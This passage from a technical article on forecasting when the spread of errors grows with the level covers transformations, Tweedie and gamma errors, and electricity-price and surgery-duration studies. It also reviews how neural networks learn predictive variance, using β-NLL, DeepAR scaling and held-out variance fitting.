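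If the forecasts are right on average, each term y − μ averages zero whatever V is. A wrong variance function therefore makes the estimates less precise but does not bias the mean in large samples. Getting the variance wrong on the log scale does bias the converted mean, as the smearing example shows. The intervals are wrong in both cases.

| Scaling exponent γ | Transformation | Error distribution with this variance |
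|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Normal |
| 1/2 | Square root | Poisson |
| Between 1/2 and 1 | Power 1 − γ | Tweedie |
| 1 | Logarithm | Gamma |
| 3/2 | 1/√y | Inverse Gaussian |

The gamma distribution allows only positive values and has a long right tail. With shape k and scale Φ, its mean is kΦ and its standard deviation is √k × Φ, which is 1/√k of the mean. If k is fixed at 4, the standard deviation is half the mean at every level.

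The Tweedie distribution has variance φμ^p, where p = 2γ. For p between 1 and 2, it describes the total of a random number of events, each of random size, such as the day's rain from several showers. It gives zero a positive probability and spreads the rest smoothly over positive amounts. With p = 1.5 and φ = 2, a mean of 2 gives a 24% chance of zero and a standard deviation of 2.4, while a mean of 20 gives a 1% chance of zero and a standard deviation of 13.4. The Tweedie distribution handles zeros without adding an arbitrary constant to the target, but it ties the chance of zero to the mean, so it will not fit a shop's sales if the zeros come from empty shelves.

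### A worked example

Suppose a shop expects its coat sales to be proportional to the number of visitors, which it knows in advance from bookings.

| Visitors | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 160 | 240 | 400 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coats sold | 12 | 17 | 34 | 44 | 92 | 100 | 232 | 255 |

The analyst

1. fits the sales rate by ordinary least squares, which gives 0.472 coats per visitor;
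2. regresses the logarithm of the absolute residuals on the logarithm of the forecasts, as in the earlier estimate of γ, and gets 0.91;
3. refits the rate with weights of 1/forecast^(2γ), which gives 0.499;
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, at γ = 0.98 and a rate of 0.503;
5. divides each residual by forecast^γ and takes the standard deviation, which gives c = 0.18.

The day with 600 visitors carries 58% of the total weight in the ordinary fit and 13% in the weighted fit. The intervals change more than the rate does. The ordinary fit uses the same standard deviation, 21 coats, for every day, so its 90% interval is 24 ± 35 coats for 50 visitors and 236 ± 35 for 500. The weighted fit gives 25 ± 7 and 251 ± 66.

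A regression on logarithms gives nearly the same result, with a median rate of 0.498 that smearing raises to a mean rate of 0.504. Eight days are far too few for a real analysis, because the standard error of γ is about 0.36.

### Electricity prices under 16 transformations

The largest comparison of transformations for one target is *Variance stabilizing transformations for electricity spot price forecasting*, a 2017 working paper by Uniejewski, Weron and Ziel. They forecast hourly day-ahead prices in 12 markets with a separate small linear regression for each hour of the day, refitted daily on the previous 730 days. The test period was about four years for 11 European markets and about one year for the twelfth. They converted every forecast back to the original currency before scoring it.

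Each figure below shows how far a method's error was above that of the best method for the same market, averaged over the 12 markets.

| Transformation | Mean absolute error | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 9.5% |
| Ranks mapped to a normal distribution | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Logarithm, mirrored for negative prices | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Box–Cox with power 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Inverse hyperbolic sine | 1.9% | 2.7% |
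| Cap at three standard deviations | 4.0% | 6.8% |
| Logistic function | 7.4% | 14.3% |

The rank method ranks each price among those in the 730-day window, then replaces it with the matching quantile of a normal distribution. The inverse step cannot return a price above the highest one in the window, which is a drawback for peaks. Uniejewski and colleagues recommend the mirrored logarithm when spikes matter most.

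The logistic function did worse than no transformation on average. It maps all prices to between 0 and 1, so a spike ends up close to 1, where the inverse function is very steep. If the scale b is €30, a forecast of 0.999 instead of 0.998 raises the predicted price by about €21.

Results differed widely between markets. In western Denmark the inverse hyperbolic sine cut the mean absolute error by 16%, from €6.20 to €5.20 per MWh. In Spain only one of the 16 transformations beat the raw prices, by a tenth of a cent, and the inverse hyperbolic sine was 5% worse. Spain's frequent zero prices may be part of the reason. *A Note on the Normalization of Spanish Electricity Spot Prices* (2016) reports that they had become common since 2010 and that existing methods failed to make the prices normally distributed.

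Part of the gain in absolute error could come from the change of target, because a forecast converted back to the original scale is close to the median, which minimises expected absolute error. Squared error improved too, so this cannot be the whole explanation. The transformation also applied to the past prices used as inputs, so old spikes had less influence on the coefficients.

Uniejewski (2025), in *Variance Stabilizing Transformations for Electricity Price Forecasting in Periods of Increased Volatility*, repeated the exercise on prices in Germany, Spain and France from 2015 to 2024, a period that includes the energy crisis. The two models were a linear regression that selects from more than 150 inputs and an average of ten neural networks with five hidden units each. The table shows the linear model's mean absolute error in euros per MWh for two lengths of training window. Each transformation's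 parameters are chosen from recent performance, and the last column shows the average of up to three forecasts that did best over the previous 56 days.

| Market and window | None | Inverse hyperbolic sine | Box–Cox | Ranks mapped to a t-distribution | Rolling average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 728 days | 16.57 | 14.87 | 14.82 | 14.15 | 13.63 |
| Germany, 1,456 days | 16.07 | 13.97 | 13.89 | 15.91 | 13.55 |
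| Spain, 728 days | 10.20 | 10.16 | 10.12 | 10.20 | 9.67 |
| Spain, 1,456 days | 10.18 | 10.06 | 9.99 | 11.47 | 9.86 |

The rank method was the best single transformation for the linear model in 11 of 15 combinations of market and window, but with the four-year window in Spain it was 13% worse than no transformation. Ranks depend on the whole price distribution in the window, and a distribution that mixes calm and crisis years probably represents neither well.

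The best single transformation cut errors by up to 14.6% for the linear model and 8.7% for the neural networks. Gains were modest in 2019 and 2020 and much larger from 2021. Transformations with parameters fixed at values from earlier papers helped little and sometimes did slightly worse than raw prices. Uniejewski expects the benefit to shrink for more flexible networks, but the study did not test this.

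Both studies scored single-number forecasts, so they do not show whether the transformations produce intervals of the right width at each price level. Forecasters who issue full distributions also use these transformations. For example, *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (2025) applies a Box–Cox transformation before fitting.

### Spread that remains after the transformation

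Johnson and colleagues found the logarithm too strong for their dengue forecasts and the square root better, but their residuals on the square-root scale were still uneven. The scatter was smallest in mild seasons and largest in severe ones, both in San Juan and in Iquitos, Peru. Overdispersion would produce this pattern. With α = 0.04, as the mean count rises from 4 to 100, the standard deviation of the square root roughly doubles, from 0.54 to 1.12, while that of the logarithm falls from 0.54 to 0.22. The correct transformation therefore lies between the two.

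They defined a season's severity by its worst week. In San Juan, more than 100 cases in that week counted as severe and fewer than 25 as mild. Selecting seasons by their outcome can exaggerate such a pattern.

They combined both approaches, keeping the square root and giving each severity class its own noise variance. Since the current season's class isn't known in advance, they made three sets of forecasts, one for each variance, and weighted them by how well each had predicted the weeks so far. Gaussian forecasts on the square-root scale can fall below zero, and squaring would turn these into positive counts. They therefore transformed the counts with √(x + 1) − 1 and inverted negative forecasts with exp(y) − 1.

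For comparison, they fitted a generalised linear model with negative binomial errors, after rejecting a Poisson version that understated the spread. The table gives average log scores for San Juan; higher scores are better.

| Method | Cases in the peak week | Timing of the peak | Season total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, three noise variances | −0.94 | −1.91 | −1.38 |
| Negative binomial model | −0.92 | −2.75 | −2.14 |
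| Original contest entry | −0.91 | −2.55 | −1.96 |

The revised method predicted timing and totals much better but was no better on the height of the peak, where a correct spread at high levels should matter most. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the noise variances, because the negative binomial model relied on weather forecasts and the contest entry mixed that model with one fitted to logarithms with constant noise.

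The spread can also still vary after a log transform. In *Predicting the Popularity of Games on Steam*, De Luisa, Hartman and colleagues (2021) forecast the number of players of 8,000 computer games in their second month, using ln(1 + players) as the target. They compared models with one spread for all games to models in which the spread depended on the game's features. The best model let both the mean and the spread vary. In a closely related model, a tenfold increase in first-month players raised the parameter that sets the spread by about 26%. The added 1 may account for some of this, since it shrinks differences between games with almost no players.

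### Surgery durations

Hospitals book operating rooms before knowing how long each operation will take, and long operations vary more than short ones. Ng, Gabriel and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Surgery Duration with Neural Heteroscedastic Regression*, used 86,796 operations from one large US health system and tested their models on 12% of them. They had removed records shorter than five minutes or longer than 24 hours. Some of the very short records may have been cancelled operations, which a scheduler still has to plan for.

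One study trained neural networks with normal, Laplace and gamma errors. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails than the normal, and its best single forecast is the median. A network with constant spread outputs only the centre of the distribution, while one with varying spread has a second output, so its spread need not follow a power of the level. The gamma network, for example, outputs the distribution's two parameters, k and Φ, separately.

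| Model | Root mean squared error, minutes | Mean absolute error, minutes | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's current method | 49.8 | 28.9 | 1.24 |
| Normal, constant spread | 43.5 | 23.9 | 1.11 |
| Normal, varying spread | 44.0 | 24.2 | 0.73 |
| Laplace, constant spread | 44.2 | 23.1 | 1.06 |
| Laplace, varying spread | 45.1 | 23.4 | 0.50 |
| Gamma, varying spread | 43.4 | 23.2 | 0.47 |

Letting the spread vary lowered the normal model's NLL by 0.38, and changing the distribution's shape from normal to gamma lowered it by another 0.27. The point forecasts hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only at average errors would have had no reason to prefer the gamma model.

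The difference appears when mistakes have unequal costs. If a minute of overrun costs four times as much as an idle minute, the best booking length is the 0.8-quantile of the duration. With normal errors and a spread of 30% of the forecast, that means booking 75 minutes for an operation forecast to take 60, and 376 minutes for one forecast to take 300. Ng and colleagues measured the trade-off between overbooked and underbooked minutes for each model. For the constant-spread models, they tried adding the same number of minutes to every forecast and multiplying every forecast by the same factor. Multiplying worked better, as we would expect if the spread were roughly proportional to the forecast.

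Modelling the spread helped only with decisions that used it. The gamma model beat all the others when the costs were unequal, but the constant-spread Laplace model was best when they were about equal, where the best booking is the median.

### Where each approach breaks down

A wrong exponent makes some intervals too wide and others too narrow. Suppose half the products in a catalogue sell 100 units and half sell 10,000, all with Poisson noise, and a forecaster takes logarithms and assumes the same spread for all of them. The true log-scale standard deviations are 0.10 for the small products and 0.01 for the large ones, but the forecaster uses the pooled value of 0.071. The 90% interval for the large products then runs from about 8,900 to 11,240, seven times as wide as it should be, while the interval for the small products contains only 76% of outcomes. Both errors would show up in a plot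 of the transformed-scale residuals against the forecast, so the analyst should repeat the earlier checks after transforming.

Targets with a ceiling need a different transformation from the logarithm, which assumes that spread keeps growing with the level. For a hotel with 200 rooms, a forecast of 190 and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.1 give a 90% interval with an upper limit of 224 rooms. For a share p with variance proportional to p(1 − p), the variance-stabilizing transformation is the arcsine of √p, which accounts for both ends of the range. Neither transformation helps when many outcomes are exactly at the limit, as with a turbine at rated power or a sold-out shop. The forecaster then has to model the probability of reaching the limit separately.

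Logarithms and weights also change how much each error counts in the fit. This does no harm if the model of the mean is right. But suppose a shop sells 0.6 coats per visitor on quiet days with 60 visitors and 0.4 on busy days with 600, and the model allows only one rate. Weighting for proportional spread gives a rate of 0.5, which forecasts 300 coats on a busy day when 240 will sell. Ordinary least squares gives 0.402, which forecasts 241 on a busy day but only 24 on a quiet day, when 36 will sell. A retailer who pays for each unsold coat would prefer the unweighted forecast, although its stated spread is wrong at both levels. It is better to let the rate depend on the number of visitors and then weight.

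## How well do neural networks learn the spread?

A neural network with one output for the mean and another for the spread can learn from past data how the spread changes, without a formula for the variance. However, the forecaster chooses the training loss and how to rescale the data before training begins, and these choices partly determine the spread the network predicts.

### What squared-error training assumes

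Minimising squared error is the same as minimising the normal NLL with one constant σ. A network trained this way does not output a spread, so a forecaster who wants intervals has to add a width afterwards. Using the standard deviation of all past errors, the obvious choice, gave a band that covered only 48% of peak hours in the earlier hourly example.

The loss also affects the predicted mean. The gradient of ½(y − μ)² with respect to μ is μ − y, so an error of 20 produces a gradient four times as large as an error of 5, even if both are pure noise. Wang and colleagues point out in *Beyond Static Uncertainty* that squared-error estimates remain unbiased when the variance changes but are less precise than they could be.

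Squared-error training can lose a lot of precision by weighting all hours equally. Suppose the forecaster estimates one offset shared by all hours from 1,000 hours of data, of which 900 have a noise standard deviation of 5 and 100 have one of 20. With equal weights, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25. Weighting each hour by 1/σ², as the normal NLL does if the variances are right, reduces it to 0.17. Squared-error training would need about 2.3 times as much data to match that. The gain applies only to what ordinary hours and peaks have in common, since ordinary hours contain no information about patterns specific to peaks.

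### Scaling by the size of the series

Retailers often train one network on thousands of products whose sales differ by factors of a thousand or more. Networks work best with inputs of similar size, so forecasters divide each series by a scale. They then multiply the network's outputs by the same scale, which links the predicted spread to the level of sales.

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a network of this kind, developed at Amazon. The network reads a series step by step and outputs the parameters of a distribution for the next value. Each series has a scale ν, equal to 1 plus the average of its recent history. For a normal distribution, the simplest rule multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by ν. If two series look alike after scaling, their forecast spreads are proportional to ν, so the scaling exponent is 1.

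For counts, DeepAR uses the negative binomial distribution, whose variance is μ + αμ². Let m and a be the network's two outputs, which a function called softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), keeps positive. The model sets μ = νm and α = a/√ν. Substituting these gives

variance = νm + (a/√ν) × ν²m² = νm + a m² ν^1.5.

For large series the second term dominates, and the standard deviation grows as ν^0.75. For small series the counting noise νm dominates, and the exponent is closer to 1/2. The network's outputs in the table are the same at every scale, with m = 1 and a = 0.5 for the negative binomial and a standard deviation of 0.245, before rescaling, for the normal.

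| Scale ν | Standard deviation, negative binomial | As a share of ν | Standard deviation, normal | As a share of ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.8 | 71% | 1.0 | 24% |
| 100 | 24 | 24% | 24 | 24% |
| 10,000 | 714 | 7% | 2,450 | 24% |

With m = 1, the negative binomial rule has the same form as the variance that Tichy and colleagues use to grade retail forecasts, and a = 0.5 almost exactly matches their standard for a "good" forecast. The rule is therefore a sensible starting point for sales. The network can depart from it only to the extent that its other inputs indicate the size of the series.

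Within one series the relation is different, because ν stays fixed while m changes. For a product with ν = 100, a promotion that raises the forecast from 100 to 300 units raises the standard deviation nearly in proportion, from 24 to 69, if a does not change. A normal distribution does not link that week's spread to its mean, so the network has to learn the connection.

Salinas and colleagues also changed how often the network trains on each series. Few products sell in large volumes, so uniform sampling rarely selects them. DeepAR instead samples training examples with probability proportional to ν. Because ν is known before the outcome, this is safer than rebalancing by outcome, which distorts the predictive distribution.

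The table compares DeepAR with two simpler versions by average quantile loss relative to the best previously published method, so lower is better. The version with a negative binomial distribution had neither scaling nor weighted sampling. The version with a normal distribution had scaling but drew its training examples uniformly.

| Data | DeepAR | Negative binomial, unscaled | Normal, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
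| Car parts, 1,046 series | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
| Amazon sales, 39,700 series | 0.77 | 1.17 | 1.21 |
| Amazon sales, 534,884 series | 0.85 | 0.93 | 1.01 |

Scaling and weighted sampling mattered most for the Amazon products, whose sales vary enormously in size. The comparison combines the effects of the two, so it is only indirect evidence for the exponent of 0.75. DeepAR also learned a seasonal pattern in the spread. Summed over all products, its intervals widened in the fourth quarter and narrowed soon afterwards, while the state-space model used for comparison assumed that uncertainty grows linearly with the horizon.

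### The same distribution with a different scaling rule

Other software scales the negative binomial differently. In *Intermittent time series forecasting*, Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026) studied products that often sell nothing, using more than 40,000 series from five data sets. Their rule multiplies the mean by the scale s and leaves the overdispersion α unchanged, so the exponent approaches 1 for large series instead of 3/4. They note that this gives a different variance from drawing samples on the small scale and multiplying them by s.

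Multiplying the samples by s and scaling the mean by s give different spreads because of counting noise. If the scaled mean is 1 and α is 0.5, the scaled variance is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. With s = 50, multiplying the samples by 50 gives a variance of 2,500 × 1.5 = 3,750 and a standard deviation of 61. Scaling the mean to 50 gives a variance of 50 + 0.5 × 2,500 = 1,300 and a standard deviation of 36. Scaling the mean is right for counts, because counting noise shrinks relative to sales as sales grow.

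The choice of scale also matters for products that rarely sell. A product that sells five units once every 50 days has an average of 0.1, and dividing by that would turn a sale of 5 into 50. Damato and colleagues therefore divide by the average of the non-zero values. DeepAR adds 1 to the average, which also avoids the problem.

They then compared error distributions, training each network ten times. With their best network, a small one called TiDE, the Tweedie distribution had a lower loss than the negative binomial at the 0.99-quantile on all five data sets, but neither was consistently better at the 0.8- to 0.95-quantiles. The choice of distribution therefore mattered most for planners who want to avoid nearly every stockout.

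### Scaling by the recent window

Many recent forecasters use instance normalisation. The network receives a window of recent values, subtracts their mean m and divides by their standard deviation v. Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, writes out what this means for a network with a spread output:

forecast mean = m + v × (network's mean), forecast spread = v × (network's spread).

When a network standardizes each input window by the window's own mean and standard deviation, the forecast spread is the network's output multiplied by that standard deviation, whatever the forecast level. Suppose electricity prices over the past week averaged €60 with a standard deviation of €4, and the network usually outputs a spread of 0.8, which gives a forecast spread of €3.20. If the weather forecast points to a shortage tomorrow, with an expected price of €150 and a true spread of €30, the network has to output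 a mean of 22.5 and a spread of 7.5. It will rarely have seen such values in training, so its interval is likely to be much too narrow. After the spike, the window's standard deviation might be €40, and the usual output of 0.8 would then give a spread of €32 for a calm day.

Instance normalisation works well when the variation in the window is mostly noise. For Poisson counts with means of 100 and 10,000, the window's standard deviation matches the noise, so the same network output gives the right spread for both. The method reproduces whatever exponent relates spread to level in the data, so the forecaster doesn't have to choose one.

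Normalising by the window's standard deviation works less well when the window contains a large predictable cycle. If demand swings by 30 units either side of its average each day and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the window's standard deviation is about 22 and the network should output 0.23. If the swing doubles in winter and the noise does not change, the same output gives a spread of almost 10. The network can correct this only if it can detect the change from the normalised pattern or other inputs.

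### Learning the spread from the likelihood

To learn the spread directly, the forecaster gives the network a second output for σ² and trains on the normal NLL,

½ ln σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The gradients for a single outcome are

- with respect to the mean: (μ − y)/σ²
- with respect to the variance: (σ² − (y − μ)²)/(2σ⁴).

The first gradient divides every error in the mean by the predicted variance, and the second pulls σ² towards the average squared error of similar cases. Dividing by the variance is the ideal weighting if the variance is noise, but at the start of training most of it comes from patterns the network has not yet learned to predict.

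Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) showed how learning the spread can go wrong in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. When a network fits some cases badly, it learns a large variance for them. The large variance shrinks their gradient on the mean, so the fit improves slowly or not at all. Cases that the network already fits well get a small variance and a growing share of the gradient.

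Suppose a network early in training forecasts peak hours 60 units too low and has learned a standard deviation of about 60 for them, although the noise in those hours is only 20. In ordinary hours, its typical error and predicted standard deviation are both 5.

| Training loss | Gradient on the mean, ordinary hour | Gradient on the mean, peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 5 | 60 |
| Normal NLL | 0.2 | 0.017 |
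| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Squared error gives the peak hour 12 times the influence of the ordinary hour, while the NLL gives it one twelfth. Seitzer and colleagues show that training the mean on the NLL is equivalent to training it with squared error on data sampled in proportion to 1/σ². Peaks make up 10% of the hours in this example but would make up only about 0.08% of that sample.

The main demonstration used a sine curve with an amplitude of 0.4 and constant noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit after 100,000 updates. The same network trained on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) still missed part of the curve after ten million updates and predicted a wide band there, as if the signal were noise. It had first fitted roughly a straight line, with a variance to match the errors, and then learned the curve from the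 left. Points in the part it missed had an effective sampling probability of about 10⁻⁵, compared with 10⁻³ under uniform sampling. The result held across optimisers and settings, although larger networks and higher learning rates generally did better.

This is an extreme case because the noise is tiny compared with the signal. A missed piece of the sine has an error of about 0.28, so its weight is about 800 times smaller than that of a well-fitted piece. In the peak-hours example, the noise keeps σ from getting very small, so the imbalance is smaller. But a network has the least data on rare peaks and is most likely to fit them badly early in training.

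### The β-NLL loss

Seitzer and colleagues proposed multiplying each case's loss by σ^(2β) and treating that factor as a constant when computing gradients. The gradient on the mean becomes

(μ − y)/σ^(2−2β).

With β = 0, the β-NLL is the ordinary NLL. With β = 1, the mean learns exactly as it would from squared error, while the network still learns a variance. "On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks" recommends β = 0.5, which divides each error by σ instead of σ². The forecaster should still compare models by the ordinary NLL, because the value of the β-NLL does not measure their quality.

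Setting β = 0.5 loses little precision when the variance really is noise. In the earlier shared-offset example, this 1/σ weighting needs 6% more data than the ideal weighting to reach the same precision, while equal weighting needs about 127% more.

They tested the losses on two tasks that require predicting how an object will move, one in a simple simulation of a sliding object and the other with a simulated robot arm. The table gives the RMSE for both tasks and the log-likelihood (higher is better) for the robot arm.

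| Training loss | RMSE, sliding object | RMSE, robot arm | Log-likelihood, robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal NLL | 0.0192 | 0.00163 | 18.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0064 | 0.00096 | 24.7 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0074 | 0.00102 | 21.3 |
| Squared error | 0.0068 | 0.00103 | – |
| t-distribution | 0.0155 | 0.00117 | 30.4 |

On the sliding-object task, the network trained on the NLL gave a fraction of the cases a high variance and essentially ignored them. These cases mattered most because they contained the physical interactions. Training with a t-distribution gave the best likelihood but less accurate means than training with the β-NLL.

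On a curve whose noise grows with the input, networks trained with each version of the β-NLL repair learned practically the same spread as networks trained with the ordinary NLL, within the range of the training data.

A forecaster can look for this fault by training the same network once on squared error and once on the NLL, then comparing the two versions' errors on held-out data at each forecast level. If the NLL version is much worse at peaks, its training has probably treated error from poor fit as noise.

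### When the learned spread collapses

A large network can also fail in the opposite way, by predicting almost no uncertainty. If it fits a training case with a residual r, the variance that minimises the NLL is r², and the loss is then ln|r| + ½, which has no lower limit as r approaches zero. A network that memorises its training data can therefore keep lowering its training loss by shrinking σ, but the small σ can produce a very large loss on new data. For example, a forecast with a predicted standard deviation of 0.5 that misses by 20 has an NLL of about 800.

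Collapse of the learned spread matters especially for peaks, because a flexible model can memorise a handful of them more easily than hundreds of ordinary days. If it does, the learned spread will be furthest below the true spread at the peaks, where the true spread is largest.

Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, studied how regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model's functions simple, affects both failures, using separate penalties for the mean and the variance. With too little regularisation on the mean, the network fits every point and the predicted variance vanishes. With a flexible variance and even a small penalty on the mean, the network can settle on a flat forecast and treat the whole signal as noise. Between these extremes, both functions adapt to the data, but the change from one failure to the other can be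 abrupt. Their analysis reduces the search for good penalties from two settings to one, but each value tried requires training the network again, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

Other fixes change the gradients used in training. The "faithful" scheme of Stirn and colleagues (2023) multiplies the mean's gradient by σ², so that the mean learns exactly as it would from squared error. It also stops the variance output from influencing the layers it shares with the mean output. Fitting the variance therefore doesn't make the point forecast worse, but the shared layers are trained only to predict the mean and may lose information that would help predict the variance.

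The earlier wind turbine example shows why that can be a problem. The turbine's mean output is similar at forecast wind speeds of 12 and 24 m/s, but its spread is not. Training layers only on the mean does little to make them represent the two speeds differently, and if they don't, a variance output computed only from those layers will predict the same spread for both.

Immer and colleagues have the network output the natural parameters η₁ = μ/σ² and η₂ = −1/(2σ²) instead of μ and σ². The gradient of the NLL with respect to η₁ is μ − y, so the error is no longer divided by the predicted variance. None of these changes to the gradient prevents the variance from collapsing, because the residuals on memorised training data are still close to zero.

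### Fitting the variance on held-out data

The direct way to prevent collapse is to learn the variance from errors on data that were not used to train the mean. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict only the mean, with a constant variance, and then froze it. They then fitted a small linear model to each layer, using held-out data, to predict the variance. The final forecast is an equally weighted mixture of normal distributions, one per layer, all with the same mean.

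Using the intermediate layers is a remedy for the turbine problem, because early layers may still contain information that is lost in later ones. In the tests, intermediate layers generally predicted the variance better than the last layer, and the mixture usually did best. Each linear model's prediction is monotone along one direction of its layer, so it cannot represent a spread that grows in every direction from the middle. To predict the U-shaped spread of German electricity prices, it would need a layer that already separates both ends from the middle.

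For a fair comparison, they gave every competing method the same held-out data and used it to fit a single constant that multiplied the predicted variances. Without this step, the competing methods had extremely poor NLLs because their variances had shrunk almost to zero. They often still ranked cases correctly from certain to uncertain, so one constant could correct much of the error. But a single constant cannot correct variances that have shrunk more at high levels of the target.

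The table gives the test NLL for five of the 13 targets. Lower is better, and figures are comparable only within a row.

| Target | Constant spread | NLL | Natural parameters | β-NLL | Faithful | Held-out variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular energy | −2.85 | −2.93 | −2.98 | −2.86 | −2.32 | −3.46 |
| Molecular polarisability | −0.41 | −1.36 | −1.29 | −1.40 | −0.67 | −1.04 |
| Age from a photograph | 3.43 | 3.37 | 3.41 | 3.32 | 3.60 | 3.25 |
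| California house prices | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Release year of a song | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.36 |

The held-out method had the best NLL on ten targets, and the β-NLL had the best on the other three. The held-out method inherits any weakness in the mean it starts from. For polarisability, the constant-spread network's results varied widely between runs, and its mean absolute error was 0.077, compared with 0.044 for the network trained on the NLL.

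Jordahn and colleagues generally did not see the neglect of badly fitted cases that Seitzer and colleagues described. On most targets, all the methods had similar point errors if training continued until the mean stopped improving. Jordahn and colleagues suspect that earlier studies stopped training when the held-out NLL was best, which can happen before the mean is good. Early stopping cannot explain the failure on the sine curve, which the network had not learned after ten million updates. Network size may explain more of the difference, because Jordahn and colleagues used large modern networks, and larger networks also did better in the sine experiments.

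The method needs little held-out data. On one molecular target, 200 held-out cases, about 0.2% of the size of the training set, were enough to outperform the rival methods. It also lowered the NLLs of two large pretrained chemistry models that would be impractical to retrain, from 0.29 to −1.36 and from −0.35 to −1.94. For a forecaster interested in peaks, the number of held-out peaks matters more than the total number of held-out cases. If one day in ten is a peak, 200 held-out days contain only about 20 peaks, too few to estimate their spread precisely.

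### Does learning the spread improve the point forecast?

The evidence conflicts. Cataldo reports that Stirn and colleagues found that learning the spread made point forecasts worse for four neural network models. Seitzer and colleagues compared training losses on 12 small public data sets. Training with squared error gave the best RMSE, or statistically tied for the best, on all 12, compared with seven for the β-NLL with β = 0.5 and five for the ordinary NLL.

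Cataldo's own study found the opposite for electricity prices. The method, Halo, gives an existing forecasting network a second output for the spread. Cataldo applied it to three networks on five markets: Nord Pool, the PJM market in the eastern United States, Belgium, France and Germany. Two used the β-NLL with β = 0.5. The third, GCGNet, had been trained on absolute error, so Halo used the matching Laplace likelihood. The table gives the errors averaged over the five markets.

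| Network | Squared error, original | Squared error, with Halo | Absolute error, original | Absolute error, with Halo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeXer | 0.312 | 0.304 | 0.264 | 0.259 |
| GCGNet | 0.344 | 0.287 | 0.284 | 0.253 |
| CrossLinear | 0.310 | 0.298 | 0.269 | 0.258 |

Halo reduced the error in 28 of 30 comparisons. Both exceptions were for TimeXer in Germany. The average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, but more than half of the largest improvement, GCGNet's, came from the German market.

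Separate tuning and extra network size seem unlikely to explain Halo's gains. Cataldo tuned the Halo versions separately, which could have favoured them, but TimeXer with Halo also beat the original on average when it kept the original settings. CrossLinear used two parallel copies of the network, one for each output, but a smaller version with a shared network did almost as well, with an average squared error of 0.299.

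Random variation is harder to rule out. Every figure comes from a single training run, and a gain of 2 or 3% could be smaller than the difference between two runs of the same network. Twenty-eight wins out of 30 are still unlikely to be due to chance alone, although the comparisons are not independent because each run supplies both a squared and an absolute error.

Cataldo suggests that both findings can be right. The volatility of electricity prices changes over time, so the spread output has a real pattern to learn, while the data used by Stirn and colleagues had no such pattern. Their models were also much smaller and did not forecast time series. This fits the calculation of the shared offset, where down-weighting noisy cases helps if the noise differs between cases, but a spread output can only add risk if it does not. The losses also differed, since two of the three Halo networks used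 one designed to avoid neglecting badly fitted cases.

Training the same networks many times on series with constant noise and on series with changing noise would test this explanation directly. Halo's results also cover only point forecasts, so they do not show whether the learned spread was right, at peaks or elsewhere.

### Carrying volatility through time

Many networks with a spread output predict the spread separately for each future step. When volatility comes in bursts, forecasts can improve if the network passes information about volatility from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues' VolDy-VAE does this with a recurrent unit that only the spread output uses, while the mean has a separate path. The unit processes the history in short segments, keeps a summary of recent volatility, and continues from that summary into the forecast period. It works like a flexible version of GARCH,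 in which the network learns how quickly a burst fades instead of using fixed coefficients.

In a test where the true spread was known, the mean followed sin(t) and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 + 0.4 cos(t). The variance in this series is not a function of the level, because the standard deviation can be 0.9 or 0.1 when the mean is zero, depending on the phase. The model's predicted spread had a correlation of 0.999 with the true spread. When the standard deviation jumped between 0.1 and 1.0 instead, the correlation was 0.985.

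The model had a lower CRPS than its closest competitor, K²VAE, on all nine public data sets, with forecasts up to 720 steps ahead on eight of them. The gap, based on averages over six training runs, ranged from 1% to 38%. K²VAE trains largely on squared error, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the NLL from that of the volatility memory. A memory of recent volatility also can't predict the first spike after a calm period, so a forecaster who expects one from the weather still needs the forecast level or the weather itself as an input to the spread.

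### Learning the spread in a second stage

Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *ProbRes*, avoid the joint training of mean and spread altogether. Their method

1. trains any point forecaster and computes its residuals;
2. trains a second forecaster to predict the logarithm of the squared residuals from earlier ones;
3. divides each residual by its predicted volatility;
4. simulates the future by drawing from these normalised residuals at random and multiplying them by the volatility predicted for each step.

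Taking logarithms separates the volatility G from the random noise η, as in the earlier estimate of γ. The second forecaster can therefore learn from ordinary squared error, with no variance in a denominator and no likelihood that can collapse. Its prediction of ln G² is off by a constant, the average of ln η². For normal errors, this makes the predicted volatility 0.53 times the true one, so a true value of 20 becomes 10.6. The normalised residuals are then 1.89 times too large, so multiplying them by the predicted volatility cancels the error (10.6 × 1.89 ≈ 20).

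The fairest comparison is with a bootstrap that draws from the residuals without first dividing them by a predicted volatility. The table shows both methods with DLinear, a simple linear forecaster. The coverage gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the actual coverage of the 90% intervals and 90%.

| Data | CRPS, bootstrap | CRPS, ProbRes | Coverage gap, bootstrap | Coverage gap, ProbRes |
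|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.017 | 0.010 | 23.5 | 4.8 |
| S&P 500 industrial shares | 0.826 | 0.816 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Electricity | 0.057 | 0.054 | 9.6 | 5.5 |

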